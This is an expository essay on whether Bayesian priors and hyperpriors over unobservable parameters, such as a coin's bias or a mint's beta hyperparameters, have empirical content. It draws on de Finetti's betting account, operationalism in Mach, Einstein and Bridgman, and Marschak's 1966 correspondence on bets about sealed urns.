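# Can Hyperpriors on Unobservable Parameters Be Given Empirical Content?

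## What do a prior and a hyperprior assign probabilities to?

In Bayesian statistics, probabilities express degrees of belief, and new data change them by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem. A Bayesian who wants to learn about a coin starts with a probability distribution over the coin's bias (its tendency to land heads) and revises that distribution as the tosses come in. The starting distribution is the *prior*. A prior usually contains adjustable numbers of its own, and a statistician who is unsure how to set them may put a second distribution, called a *hyperprior*, over those numbers.

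People can observe heads and tails, but not a coin's bias. One influential account measures a probability by the bets a person would accept, and a bet needs an outcome that somebody can check. On this account, it is unclear what a prior on the bias means, and a hyperprior is one step further from anything checkable.

### Degrees of belief as betting prices

Bruno de Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, described probability as the feeling that makes a person more or less confident that something is true or will happen. On this view, each probability belongs to a particular person and concerns a single well-specified event, such as a certain ship sinking on its next voyage or a certain student passing a certain examination. This degree of belief is called a *personal probability*, or subjective probability.

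Betting turns the feeling into a number. In the standard bet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* takes from de Finetti, the buyer pays $qS$ for a ticket that pays a stake $S$ if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. With a stake of one dollar, the price is $q$ dollars. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for 60 cents, their probability for the statement is 0.6.

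*Coherence* is the requirement that a person's bets never add up to a guaranteed loss, and De Finetti called prices that allow such a loss incoherent. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives an example. Someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its negation, and so will pay 51 cents for a ticket on each. The two tickets cost $1.02 together and exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens. If the two prices had added up to less than a dollar, a bookmaker could have guaranteed the person a loss by buying the tickets instead of selling them.

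A person's betting prices are coherent if and only if they obey the ordinary rules of probability. If the prices break one of the rules, some set of bets at those prices loses for certain. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices loses for certain. The encyclopedia adds that the loss is sure only if the parties actually place the bets and settle them, a condition that is easy to overlook when the bets are on coins.

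Prices measure belief imperfectly, because people can refuse to bet and may have reasons to quote a price that differs from what they think. De Finetti accepted this and allowed belief to be measured less directly. One example, borrowed from the British statistician Dennis Lindley, concerns a chemical engineer who would not put a number on the chance that a process would fail. Lindley asked what the engineer would pay for a device that made the process certain to work. After some bargaining they settled on 750 dollars, and dividing that by the cost of a failure gives the engineer's probability of failure.

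A second method replaces the bookmaker with a penalty. The person states a probability $q$ for an event, everybody waits to see whether the event happens, and a formula called a *scoring rule* then fixes the person's score. Take the quadratic rule, with a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it does not. A person whose real degree of belief is $r$ expects a penalty of

$$r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2=(q-r)^2+r(1-r),$$

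which is smallest when $q=r$. Somebody who is 70 per cent sure expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90 per cent. Not every plausible formula has this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between $q$ and the outcome (1 or 0), the same person expects to lose 0.42 by honestly saying 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when a forecaster's true opinion is the one report that gives the best expected score.

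In their definition, the score depends on the forecast and on "the event or value that materializes", so a scoring rule, like a bet, needs a known outcome.

### One coin

An *observable* is an event or quantity whose value people can find out, so they can settle a bet on it. The result of the next coin toss is an observable, and so is the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. A *parameter* is a quantity in a statistical model that fixes the probabilities of the data but is not itself part of the data. In the usual model of coin tossing, the parameter is the bias $p$. Given $p$, each toss lands heads with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a particular sequence of $n$ tosses containing $s$ heads has probability $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$.

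For the prior over $p$ statisticians commonly choose a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(p\mid a,b)=\frac{p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}}{B(a,b)}.$$

The denominator $B(a,b)$ is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. The distribution's average is $a/(a+b)$, and the larger $a+b$ is, the more tightly the curve bunches around that average. With $a=b=1$, the curve is flat and every bias is equally probable. With $a=b=50$, nearly all the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

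A person with a prior over $p$ also has, whether they have worked them out or not, probabilities for the tosses. To get them, one takes the probability of the tosses at each value of $p$ and averages over the prior. For a single head this gives

$$\int_0^1 p\,f(p\mid a,b)\,dp=\frac{a}{a+b},$$

which under the flat prior is 1/2. For two heads in a row the flat prior gives $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp=1/3$. (A person certain that the coin was fair would say 1/4.) The difference arises because a first head is some evidence of a bias towards heads, and it lifts the price of a second from 1/2 to 2/3.

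The averaging removes $p$ and gives a *predictive distribution* over observables alone. The prior predictive distribution covers tosses before any data are in, and the posterior predictive distribution covers further tosses after some data are in. Under the flat prior, after $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on any future toss is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is known as Laplace's rule of succession. De Finetti thought this number was probably of more practical interest than the revised distribution for $p$.

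Under the flat prior, the predictive distribution assigns probability 1/12 to two heads followed by a tail, and the same probability to each of the other two orders of those results. A person judges tosses *exchangeable* when the probability they assign to a set of results does not depend on the order. This is weaker than judging the tosses independent, since under the flat prior the probability of heads rises from 1/2 on the first toss to 3/4 after two heads. The judgment of exchangeability concerns only the tosses, not the coin's bias, but de Finetti's representation theorem derives a prior over the bias from it.

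### Many coins from one mint

Suppose now that a single mint has struck many coins with different biases. The example comes from *Bernoulli Likelihood with Hierarchical Prior*, a chapter of John Kruschke's textbook on Bayesian data analysis. Coin $j$ has bias $p_j$, and the biases follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. These two numbers now describe the mint, because they determine whether its coins lean towards heads and how much the coins differ from one another. They are *hyperparameters*, which means parameters of a prior. The statistician does not know their values, and the distribution $g(a,b)$ that the statistician puts over them is the hyperprior.

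If coin $j$ shows a particular sequence with $s_j$ heads in $n_j$ tosses, the joint distribution of everything in the model is

$$g(a,b)\;\prod_{j} f(p_j\mid a,b)\;\prod_{j} p_j^{\,s_j}(1-p_j)^{\,n_j-s_j}.$$

The factors concern, from left to right, the mint, the coins and the tosses. Each depends only on the level just above it, so once a coin's bias is given, the mint makes no further difference to how that coin lands. *Hierarchical Models*, a reworking of Kruschke's examples in computer code, quotes the textbook's definition of a *hierarchical model* as any model that factors into such a chain of dependencies.

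The averaging now takes two steps. Averaging over each $p_j$ leaves a ratio of the constants that appeared in the beta distribution, and averaging over $a$ and $b$ as well leaves

$$P(\text{tosses})=\int\!\!\int g(a,b)\,\prod_j\frac{B(a+s_j,\;b+n_j-s_j)}{B(a,b)}\;da\,db.$$

The left-hand side is a probability for heads and tails that no longer contains the biases or the hyperparameters, and a person can quote a price for a bet on it.

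Suppose someone's hyperprior gives probability 1/2 to each of two settings of the mint: $a=8$ and $b=2$, which produces coins that average 80 per cent heads, and $a=2$ and $b=8$, which produces coins that average 20 per cent. This person's probability of heads on the first toss of any coin is 0.50. The probability of two heads from the same coin is about 0.35, and the probability of one head from each of two different coins is 0.34, where independence would give 0.25. A single head from the first coin therefore raises the probability of heads on a second, untossed coin from 0.50 to 0.68, because it is evidence about the mint's setting, which is the only link between the two coins.

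When the coins come from a mint, this person treats the tosses of any one coin as exchangeable, and the coins as exchangeable with each other. They do not treat all the tosses together as exchangeable, because they consider two heads from the same coin slightly more probable than two heads from different coins.

How much the tosses change the estimate of the mint's typical bias (strictly, the peak of the beta curve) depends on the rest of the model. *Hierarchical Models* fits two versions of the model to the same data, 9 heads in 12 tosses of one coin. In the first version, the mint's coins are all very alike and the hyperprior for the typical bias is vague. The tosses raise the average estimate of the typical bias from 0.5 to a little under 0.7. In the second version, the coins vary widely and the hyperprior is concentrated around one half. The tosses raise the average estimate only to about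 0.52, and nearly all of the adjustment is in the estimate of the coin's own bias.

A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, applies the same structure to real data, with baseball players in place of coins and hits in place of heads. It uses 18 players from the 1970 season, each with 45 turns at bat. Treating all the players as identical gives everyone a chance of success of about 0.27. Treating them as unrelated gives estimates from 0.40 for Roberto Clemente down to 0.17 for Max Alvis, a spread that the case study describes as almost certainly too wide. The hierarchical model lies between the two, with one beta distribution for the whole population of players and a hyperprior over its average and concentration. The players' hits in the rest of the season are observable, so the models can be checked against them. Clemente got 127 hits in 367 further attempts, a rate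 of 0.35, and Alvis got 14 in 70, a rate of 0.20. Both rates had moved towards the middle, the direction in which a hierarchical model pulls extreme estimates.

The hyperprior in that study can hardly be called anyone's betting opinion. Its density for the concentration $\kappa$ is proportional to $\kappa^{-2.5}$ above 1, following a standard textbook. *What is a prior distribution?* (2012), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the general point with a bathroom scale that is accurate to about 0.1 kg. For the weight of the person standing on it, an analyst may use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. The calculation works, but the prior would be absurd as a belief, because it puts half its probability on negative weights and less than one per cent between 0 and 200 kg. The post instead treats the whole joint distribution as a model, a set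 of assumptions that express somebody's beliefs in some settings but not in others. That seems right as a description of practice, but it leaves open what an assumption about the concentration of a beta distribution is an assumption about.

### What would settle the bet?

A bet on the next toss is settled when the coin lands, but a bet that $p$ is greater than one half is never settled in this way, even after many tosses. Under the model, a coin with $p$ exactly equal to 0.5 will show between 469 and 531 heads in a thousand tosses about 95 per cent of the time, so a result of 510 heads would not require either side to pay.

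Scoring rules do no better. *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* develops the mathematics for scoring an entire curve, such as a beta distribution, but scoring a prior for $p$ this way would require the true value of $p$, which nobody has.

De Finetti made the difficulty clearer with two urn examples. In the first, somebody picks an urn at random from 1,000,001 urns, each holding a million balls, with the number of white balls running from none in the first urn to a million in the last. They then draw balls from the chosen urn, returning each one before the next draw. The proportion of white balls corresponds to $p$. It is hidden but real, and looking inside the urn would settle a bet on it. The second example, Pólya's urn, starts with one white ball and one black, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour. Two whites in a row have probability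 $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$, the same as two heads under the flat prior. Pólya's urn matches the flat prior exactly for sequences of any length, and the first example matches it with a minute error. But Pólya's urn has no fixed proportion to bet on. De Finetti called the parameter in this second case "mythical", a fiction that lets us reason as if it existed.

Someone who sees only the colours of the balls cannot tell which urn they come from. It is not obvious which urn a coin resembles. Its shape and weight surely affect how it lands, but it has no balls inside to count.

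A bet on the mint's parameters, $a$ and $b$, is even harder to settle. One would first want the biases of the coins, and nobody knows how to read those off. Even a complete and exact list of the biases would be only a sample from the beta distribution that $a$ and $b$ describe, so it would leave $a$ and $b$ uncertain, just as a thousand tosses leave $p$ uncertain. The hyperprior is a distribution over $a$ and $b$, and whoever chose its shape might be unsure about that too, which would be a reason to add another distribution over the possible shapes.

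## What does it mean to demand an operational definition?

De Finetti's insistence on bets that somebody can settle came from physics. In a 1972 passage quoted in Joseph Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti wrote that probability "ought to be operationally defined" and credited the idea to the physicists Ernst Mach, Albert Einstein and Percy Bridgman. An *operational definition* defines a quantity by the procedure that measures it. All three physicists used such definitions, but they did not agree on how much of a theory needs them.

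### Mass, simultaneity and length

Newton defined mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which one finds by multiplying its density by its volume. This is little help to anyone who wants to compare two bodies, because density is itself mass divided by volume. Mach, an Austrian experimental physicist, proposed a replacement, which Gori and Guzzardi, in *Ernst Mach*, set out step by step. Two bodies have equal mass if, when they act on each other, they give each other equal and opposite accelerations. If body A accelerates at $\varphi$ and body B accelerates the other way at $\varphi'$, then

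$$\frac{m_B}{m_A}=\frac{\varphi}{\varphi'}.$$

If a spring between two carts, A and B, pushes them apart, and A picks up speed three times as fast as B, then B has three times the mass of A.

The definition gives a cart a mass only in relation to other carts, and it relies on the measured ratios between carts being consistent. If B has three times the mass of A, and C has twice the mass of B, a direct comparison of C with A has to give six. Experiments could have given seven, in which case no single list of numbers could have served as the masses. Erik Banks, whom Gori and Guzzardi quote, concludes that Mach was always defining values for a whole system of masses.

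Mach rejected quantities that could not be determined by comparison. Newton had described an absolute time that flows evenly whatever happens in the world. Mach objected that it could not be measured against any motion and called it "an idle metaphysical conception", in a passage that Norton reproduces in *Einstein for Everyone*.

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, asked what it means to give the time of an event. To say that a train arrives at seven is to say that its arrival and the small hand's pointing to seven are simultaneous. That is clear enough when the watch is on the platform. When the events are far apart, an observer at A has one clock, an observer at B has another, and so far nothing connects the two readings. Einstein connected them with light. A flash leaves A when the clock there reads $t_A$, reflects off B when the clock there reads $t_B$, and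 gets back to A at $t'_A$. By definition, the clocks are synchronous if

$$t_B-t_A=t'_A-t_B.$$

If the flash leaves A at noon and returns ten seconds later, the clock at B must have read five seconds past noon when the flash arrived.

The clock at A can measure the ten seconds, but not how they divide between the outward and return journeys. Einstein stipulated that they divide equally. The standard English translation makes this sound stricter than it was. It says that a common time cannot be defined at all without the stipulation, whereas the original, as Norton corrects the translation, says only that the stipulation allows one to determine a common time.

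Observers moving relative to each other can follow Einstein's procedure and still disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, a consequence he had not stipulated. Suppose that A and B sit at the two ends of a rod that travels at half the speed of light, with A at the back, and that their clocks agree with the clocks of people at rest. For the people at rest, B moves away from the flash on its way out and A moves towards it on its way back, so the outward journey takes three times as long as the return. Observers who travel with the rod apply Einstein's test, find the two intervals unequal and conclude that their clocks are not synchronous.

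According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the American physicist Bridgman reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. This gave him practical reasons to think about procedures. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) turned Einstein's treatment of simultaneity into a rule for every concept: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". By this rule, the length of a house is the number of times a measuring rod fits along it. Astronomers can't lay rods to the moon, so they time a light signal there and back, and Bridgman counted the length they measure as a different concept. He let physicists use one name for both concepts as long as the two procedures agree wherever both apply. Where no procedure applies, his rule gives a concept no meaning. Mach had dismissed absolute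 time as worthless to science, but Bridgman objected even to saying that it does not exist, because he held that the phrase "absolute time" meant nothing.

### How far Einstein followed Mach

Bridgman admitted that Einstein had never stated this rule, and inferred it from the way Einstein worked. Historians still disagree about the philosophy behind that work. Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, starts from a 1915 letter in which Einstein credited Mach "and still much more Hume". On Norton's account, Einstein learned from both that a concept represents something real only so far as experience supports it, and that the rest is fiction. Mach would have discarded the fiction, but Einstein kept distant simultaneity, recognised that it was partly arbitrary, and fixed it with a definition of his own choosing. He later wrote to Michele Besso that Mach's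 approach could not give birth to anything living and could "only stamp out harmful vermin". According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), the historian John Stachel instead holds that Einstein took from Hume the idea that space and time consist of relations.

The philosopher Elie Zahar went further than Norton and argued that Einstein's definition of simultaneity broke one of Mach's cardinal principles. Feyerabend (1980), in *Zahar on Mach, Einstein and Modern Science*, replied that Mach had no such principle. Mach discussed measuring time by the angle through which the earth has turned, or by the logarithm of that angle, and he treated the choice as a stipulation. His definition of mass also relied on theory, since he acknowledged that it depends on bodies having some quality that determines accelerations.

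Feyerabend's quotations are good evidence that Mach allowed arbitrary definitions. They are weaker evidence against Norton, who asks what Einstein found in Mach. The letter to Besso suggests that Einstein found a critic who only rejected ideas without supplying new ones.

Einstein's later view of Bridgman's rule is clearer. In a 1949 volume of essays about Einstein, Bridgman complained that general relativity marked a return to the uncritical habits of thought that special relativity had exposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need a separate operational test for each of its assertions.

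Einstein (1949), in *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms*, made a similar point about a single radioactive atom. Quantum theory gives the probability of finding the emitted particle in a given place, but not a moment at which the atom decays. A strict positivist concludes that talk of such a moment is meaningless unless an experiment can determine it. Einstein rejected this test and asked instead whether it is reasonable to posit a moment of decay, given the theory as a whole and how well it makes sense of what people observe. By that standard, it might be reasonable to posit a coin's bias even though nobody can observe it directly.

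### De Finetti's version

In a 1931 essay, published in English as *Probabilism* (1989), de Finetti called his point of view analogous to Mach's positivism, except that each person's "positive facts" are only that person's own impressions. He also denied that probability has any objective value. Whatever probability someone gives to an event, he wrote, no experience can prove that person right or wrong.

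De Finetti's example was a numerologist who is convinced that 7 and 39 will come up in the lottery. If the numerologist gives them probabilities of 9/10 and 8/10, coherence requires a probability of at least 7/10 that both come up, because the probability that at least one doesn't is at most 1/10 plus 2/10. De Finetti was willing to call this person crazy, but he thought that calling the two initial probabilities mistaken made no more sense than telling someone who loves castor oil that they are wrong.

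De Finetti made the connection to physics explicit in his Paris lectures of 1937, which refer to Bridgman's book. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, quotes the central passage, where de Finetti says that every notion is "only a word without meaning" until people know how to verify, in practice, statements that use it. His main illustration was Einstein's light signals, but he also used an old dispute in mathematics over whether the infinite sum $1-1+1-1+\dots$ equals one half. Its running totals alternate between 1 and 0, so it has no limit in the ordinary sense. The averages of those totals do approach one half, which is the sum's limit under Ernesto Cesàro's definition. The dispute is resolved once people specify which definition they are using.

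De Finetti later summed up his view in the slogan "probability does not exist". He meant that there is no such thing as *chance*, that is, probability as a feature of the physical world rather than of anyone's opinion. This matters for priors because a prior over a coin's bias is most naturally read as an opinion about the coin's chance of landing heads. De Finetti could not accept that reading because, as Berkovitz notes, he rejected the idea that personal probabilities are guesses about objective ones. Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who sympathised with de Finetti, complained that the slogan made personal probability look arbitrary, especially to physicists and forensic scientists.

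De Finetti held that only verifiable events have probabilities, but he did not define "verifiable". He called the notion vague, thought it came in degrees, and accepted some highly theoretical or idealised forms of verification. His requirement is therefore less restrictive about unobservable parameters than it first appears.

### Does a bet define a probability or measure it?

Many philosophers read de Finetti as a strict follower of Bridgman who defines a person's probability as the price at which they would bet. Berkovitz argues instead that the bet only measures an opinion the person already has, much as a voltmeter measures a battery's voltage.

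Some of the evidence is in de Finetti's wording. In 1974 he described an operational definition as one based on a criterion "which allows us to measure" the quantity, and he called a person's opinions "not directly observable". He also worried that a betting price can misstate an opinion, for instance because people do not value money in proportion to its amount. That could not happen if the price were the probability by definition. De Finetti later preferred scoring rules to bets, and Berkovitz finds no sign that he thought this changed the definition.

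Berkovitz also argues from de Finetti's restriction of probability to verifiable events. People can quote a price for a bet that nobody will ever settle. If a probability were only a quoted price, statements about unobservable things would have probabilities too, and de Finetti would have had no reason to exclude them. On Berkovitz's reading, he excluded them because a probability is an instrument for coping with uncertainty, and an expectation that can never be checked against an outcome is of no use. Such expectations also could not be called incoherent, since bets that are never settled never produce a loss.

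There is evidence on the other side. De Finetti wrote that a notion needs an operational definition to have "an effective meaning", and in one passage he said that the number a person's decisions reveal is "by definition" that person's probability. Berkovitz attributes this to careless wording. Suppes thinks de Finetti was more deeply committed to pragmatism and operationalism than any other major figure in the foundations of probability.

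The two accounts conflict less than they seem. The 1937 lectures, on which Suppes relies, say that a notion needs a method of verification to have meaning, but they don't equate the meaning with the method, whereas Bridgman did in 1927. Berkovitz seems right that de Finetti never consistently equated a probability with a betting price, and Suppes seems right that de Finetti accepted a probability only if there was some practical way to check what it is about. Calling the bet a measurement therefore does little to defend a prior on a coin's bias. It lets someone hold an opinion before anybody offers a bet, but de Finetti still wanted the opinion to concern something people can find out.

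### Objections and replies

By the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers had turned against operationalism. One complaint was that scientists measure a single quantity in many ways. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a separate concept for each procedure would break science into countless pieces. Norton illustrates the point with a length measured by rulers on Wednesdays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman replied that physicists should not take the unity of a concept for granted. If two procedures agree wherever both apply, they may be measuring the same thing, but physicists have to demonstrate that they are.

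The same problem arises for personal probability, since bets and scoring rules are different procedures. The quadratic rule rewards honest reports, which gives some reason to think both procedures measure the same number. But this argument requires the person to have a degree of belief before the scoring begins. A strict operationalist cannot assume that, so the argument works better for Berkovitz's de Finetti than for Bridgman.

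Donald Gillies objected that if a procedure defines a quantity, nobody can ask whether the procedure is a good one. But people do ask, as they did about the temperature scale that the potter Josiah Wedgwood devised in the eighteenth century. Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, at temperatures where mercury vaporises and glass melts, so he based a scale on how much pieces of clay shrink in great heat. Converted to Fahrenheit, his reading for his air-furnace was 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell found Wedgwood's figures hard to believe, because anyone who works with silver crucibles knows that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat. He was relying on ordinary experience of fires, fuel and melting metal, which gave "temperature" a meaning beyond the range of any trusted thermometer. The encyclopedia takes this as a reason to widen the notion of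 an operation to include what people do with hot things as well as how they measure them.

Dispositions raise a different problem. Suppose "soluble" means "if somebody puts it in water, it dissolves". On the plainest logical reading, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a stone that never touches water counts as soluble. The definition has to say that the thing *would* dissolve, and nobody can check that for a lump of sugar that burns before it gets wet. Most personal probabilities can't be checked either, because nobody ever offers the bets. De Finetti responded by allowing experiments that are "at least conceptually feasible" on a person who may be "real or hypothetical". This is reasonable, but it is hard to say which experiments qualify. Opening an urn that its owner has sealed is conceptually feasible, but it is much less clear whether tossing a coin forever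 is.

The most serious objection is that science needs quantities with no measuring procedure of their own. Bridgman himself cited the stress inside a solid body, which no instrument can reach. He accepted such quantities as long as the theory containing them connects with physical operations somewhere. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out that this was Einstein's position too.

Bridgman also counted calculations as operations, calling them "paper-and-pencil" operations. Henry Margenau, another physicist, objected that the rule excludes too much if only laboratory procedures count, and almost nothing if calculations count as well. With calculations allowed, any hyperprior qualifies, because anyone can perform the integral that turns a distribution over a mint's parameters into probabilities for heads and tails. In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his statement equating meaning with operations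 went too far when taken out of context. Fifteen years later, he told a conference on operationalism that he felt he had "created a Frankenstein".

### Three demands of different strength

A concern with *empirical content*, or how much a theory implies about what people will observe, survives these objections. The philosopher Karl Popper measured it by what a theory rules out. That measure works poorly for probabilistic theories, because a model in which a coin has a bias of 0.6 rules out no sequence of heads and tails. De Finetti agreed in his later lectures that nothing can refute a probabilistic theory, although people may have good reason to replace one that predicts badly. A statistical model's empirical content must therefore lie in the probabilities it gives to observables. Someone who asks for such content may be making any of three demands.

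**Separate measurement.** The strictest demand is Bridgman's of 1927, that every quantity have its own measuring procedure. A person's probability of heads on the next toss meets it, at least roughly, because people can bet on the toss. Plenty of good physics does not. In a discussion recorded in *Operational Analysis and the Nature of Some Physical Concepts*, Herbert Dingle gave the example of a diffraction grating, a plate of fine parallel lines that physicists use to find the wavelength $\lambda$ of light. The equation is

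$$d\sin\theta=m\lambda,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the lines, $\theta$ is the angle at which the light emerges, and $m$ is a whole number that counts the spectra outward from the centre. An experimenter determines $d$, $\theta$ and $m$ directly, but never $\lambda$.

A weaker demand, **identification**, is that observables, together with the theory, fix the quantity's value. The wavelength of light meets this demand. If a diffraction grating's lines are 2,000 nanometres apart and the second spectrum appears at 30 degrees, the wavelength must be 500 nanometres. In statistics, a parameter is *identifiable* if the probabilities of the observables determine it uniquely. A coin's bias is identifiable in the usual model because different biases give different probabilities of heads, even though no actual run of tosses settles which bias is right.

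Some parameters fail this demand but still affect what we observe. Suppose a counter on a river detects each passing salmon with a fixed probability, and the fish arrive independently at a steady average rate. A hundred fish an hour with a detection probability of 0.5 produce the same distribution of counts as two hundred fish an hour with a detection probability of 0.25, so no number of counts can distinguish the two cases. But if the number of fish doubles and the detection probability stays the same, the average count doubles too.

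The weakest demand is for a **predictive difference**. Changing the quantity, with everything else held fixed, must change the probability of something observable. The salmon example meets this demand. The standard example of a quantity that fails it is speed through the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. In Hendrik Lorentz's theory, motion through the ether shortens rods and slows clocks by exactly the amount needed to make the motion undetectable. Einstein's theory makes the same predictions without a state of rest in the ether.

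Philosophers disagree about what follows when a quantity fails even this demand. Giovanni Vailati, an Italian pragmatist whom de Finetti admired and Suppes quotes, reported Charles Peirce's view that two assertions which lead people to expect the same experiences are two ways to say the same thing. Norton thinks this goes too far. He argues that people understand what it would mean for the ether to have a state of rest but have no good reason to believe that it has one. Suppose two statisticians choose different hyperpriors but agree on the probability of every observable event. For Peirce and Vailati, they hold the same opinion and have written it in two ways. On Norton's view, their opinions may differ, though no observation could give either statistician a reason to change.

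## What could a bet on an unobservable parameter be?

In February 1966 the statistician Morris DeGroot gave a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, about when to stop collecting data. In one of his problems, an experimenter pays a fixed cost $c$ for each observation and, on stopping, receives the value of the last one. The observations come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean $\theta$, for which the experimenter has a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. An experimenter who stops after $n$ observations gains $X_n-nc$, and $\theta$ does not appear in that formula.

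The economist Jacob Marschak, who chaired the seminar, understood what it meant to bet on the observations but not what it would mean to bet on $\theta$. He wrote a note about the problem, asked other specialists what they thought, and received eleven letters. *Personal Probabilities of Probabilities* (Marschak, 1974) contains the note and the letters.

### Urns that nobody will open

If people can draw balls from a sealed urn, they can bet on the colour of the next one, because they will see it, but they can't settle a bet on the urn's contents unless somebody opens it. Marschak wrote that "most laws, theories, hypotheses are urns sealed forever."

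He accepted only a choice between bets as evidence of a personal probability, because he thought a number that somebody states would predict only what that person will say next. His preferred instrument was a clock dial with a spinning hand, an idea he took from the mathematician Émile Borel. One first checks that the person doesn't mind which of two equal arcs they bet on. If they would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on the hand stopping within a 30-degree arc, but would not rather bet on rain than on the hand stopping within a 60-degree arc, their probability of rain lies between 1/12 and 1/6. Trying other arcs narrows the range. The prize is the same for both bets, so it doesn't matter how much the person values money.

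The dial works for the next ball but not for the contents of a sealed urn, because nobody would ever know whether to hand over the prize. Marschak suggested inferring a person's prior over the contents from their bets on the balls. This inference raises its own mathematical questions.

Marschak reported in 1974 that most of the correspondents had agreed with him that a probability for a hypothesis is a figure of speech, an "as if". He seems to have overstated the agreement. Only DeGroot and Leonard Savage, who had written the standard American book on personal probability, plainly agreed with him, and at least three of the others saw no real difficulty.

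### Bets on data instead

Savage explains in his letter that a statistician who says the observations are normal around $\theta$, and $\theta$ is normal around $\mu$, may be using a figure of speech, meaning only that the observations behave as they would if such a constant existed. Stated without $\theta$, the same opinion is that each observation has mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, and any two observations have covariance $\sigma^2$.

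Suppose $\mu=10$ and $\sigma^2=3$. Each observation then has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, and the correlation between any two is 3/4. If the first observation turns out to be 14, the expected value of the second rises from 10 to 13. Opinions like these are all DeGroot's experimenter needs to decide when to stop. DeGroot took the same view of coins and called a coin's unknown $p$ "fictional".

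Savage added that the reading depends on the context, and that $\theta$ may sometimes be a real quantity that somebody could measure. When it isn't, it is hard to say what someone means by giving a hypothesis about $\theta$ a high probability. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo pressed this question in a blog debate, *Query* (Mayo, 2012). The statistician Christian Hennig replied on de Finetti's behalf that such a person gives new observations roughly the probabilities they would have if the hypothesis were true. Mayo wanted more, because scientists also try to understand and change whatever produces the observations. Hennig conceded that de Finetti's approach has little to offer someone who wants to do this for reasons other than prediction.

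Robert Schlaifer of Harvard changed the subject of the bet from the bias $p$ to the fraction of heads in a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$) of tosses. He chose a finite number because he wasn't quite sure what he would mean by the fraction in an infinite number of tosses. He argued that giving $p$ the same distribution as the finite fraction would lead to no error of practical interest.

He was right, and the number of tosses can often be much smaller. Under the flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 in a thousand tosses is equally probable. The probability of at most 600 heads is therefore 601/1001, or about 0.6004, while the probability that the bias is at most 0.6 is exactly 0.6. A ticket on the tosses, which two people could settle in an afternoon, should cost almost the same as the impossible ticket on the bias.

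Finer questions about a coin's bias need more tosses. Someone who is certain that a coin is exactly fair gives no probability to a bias above 0.505, but should still pay about 36 cents for a one-dollar ticket on more than 505 heads in a thousand tosses. For a ticket on more than 505,000 heads in a million tosses, the fair price is practically zero. A googolplex of tosses is enough for any question anybody is likely to ask. But even a billion tosses, at one a second, would take more than thirty years, and the coin's bias would probably change as it wore down.

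In the Harvard economist Robert Dorfman's view, people never bet on anything except probabilities. A roulette player who is equally willing to bet on red and on black reveals a belief that the wheel is well balanced, and a neighbour who bets according to a system reveals a belief that the wheel's behaviour changes over time.

The bets of Dorfman's gambler reveal less about his opinion of the wheel than Dorfman supposed. Ignoring the green zero, someone who is sure that the wheel favours one colour by 60 to 40, but has no idea which, is as willing to bet on red as on black, just like someone who is sure that the wheel is fair. To tell the two apart, one has to offer a bet on two spins. For a ticket that pays a dollar if both spins land on red, the person who is sure the wheel is fair should pay 25 cents, and the other should pay 26, since the average of 0.36 and 0.16 is 0.26. So bets can reveal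 something about a person's opinion of the wheel, but only if they cover several spins together, and they are still bets on where the ball lands.

### Bets that nobody will settle

Schlaifer did not think anybody had to make the googolplex of tosses. He could imagine betting on the number of heads in $n$ tosses just as well when he knew that the tosses would never happen. Decision makers often do something similar. Suppose a manager thinks that one promotional campaign has a 1/2 chance of success and another has a 3/4 chance, but chooses the first because it costs less. Nobody will ever find out whether the second would have succeeded, yet the two probabilities seem to have the same kind of meaning. Schlaifer didn't care whether an observer could verify either of them.

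This is a good reply to anyone who demands that every bet actually be settled, but it doesn't quite answer Marschak. The firm could have run the second campaign and seen how it went, whereas nobody has described a course of action that would settle a bet on a coin's exact bias.

Koichi Miyasawa of the University of Tokyo wrote that a reasonable person can contemplate an imaginary bet that pays a prize if between 10 and 30 per cent of the balls in the urn are red, and can compare it with a bet on the clock hand, even if no one will ever learn the true percentage. He argued that a ban on such bets would exclude too much. For example, a passenger about to board a plane surely has a personal probability that it will crash, but can't find out whether it does before either arriving safely or dying.

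The example shows that the bettor need not survive to learn the result, but not that a bet can do without one. If the plane crashes, other people will know, and the passenger's family could collect the winnings, as they do with flight insurance. Nobody could similarly observe $\theta$ and collect on a bet about it.

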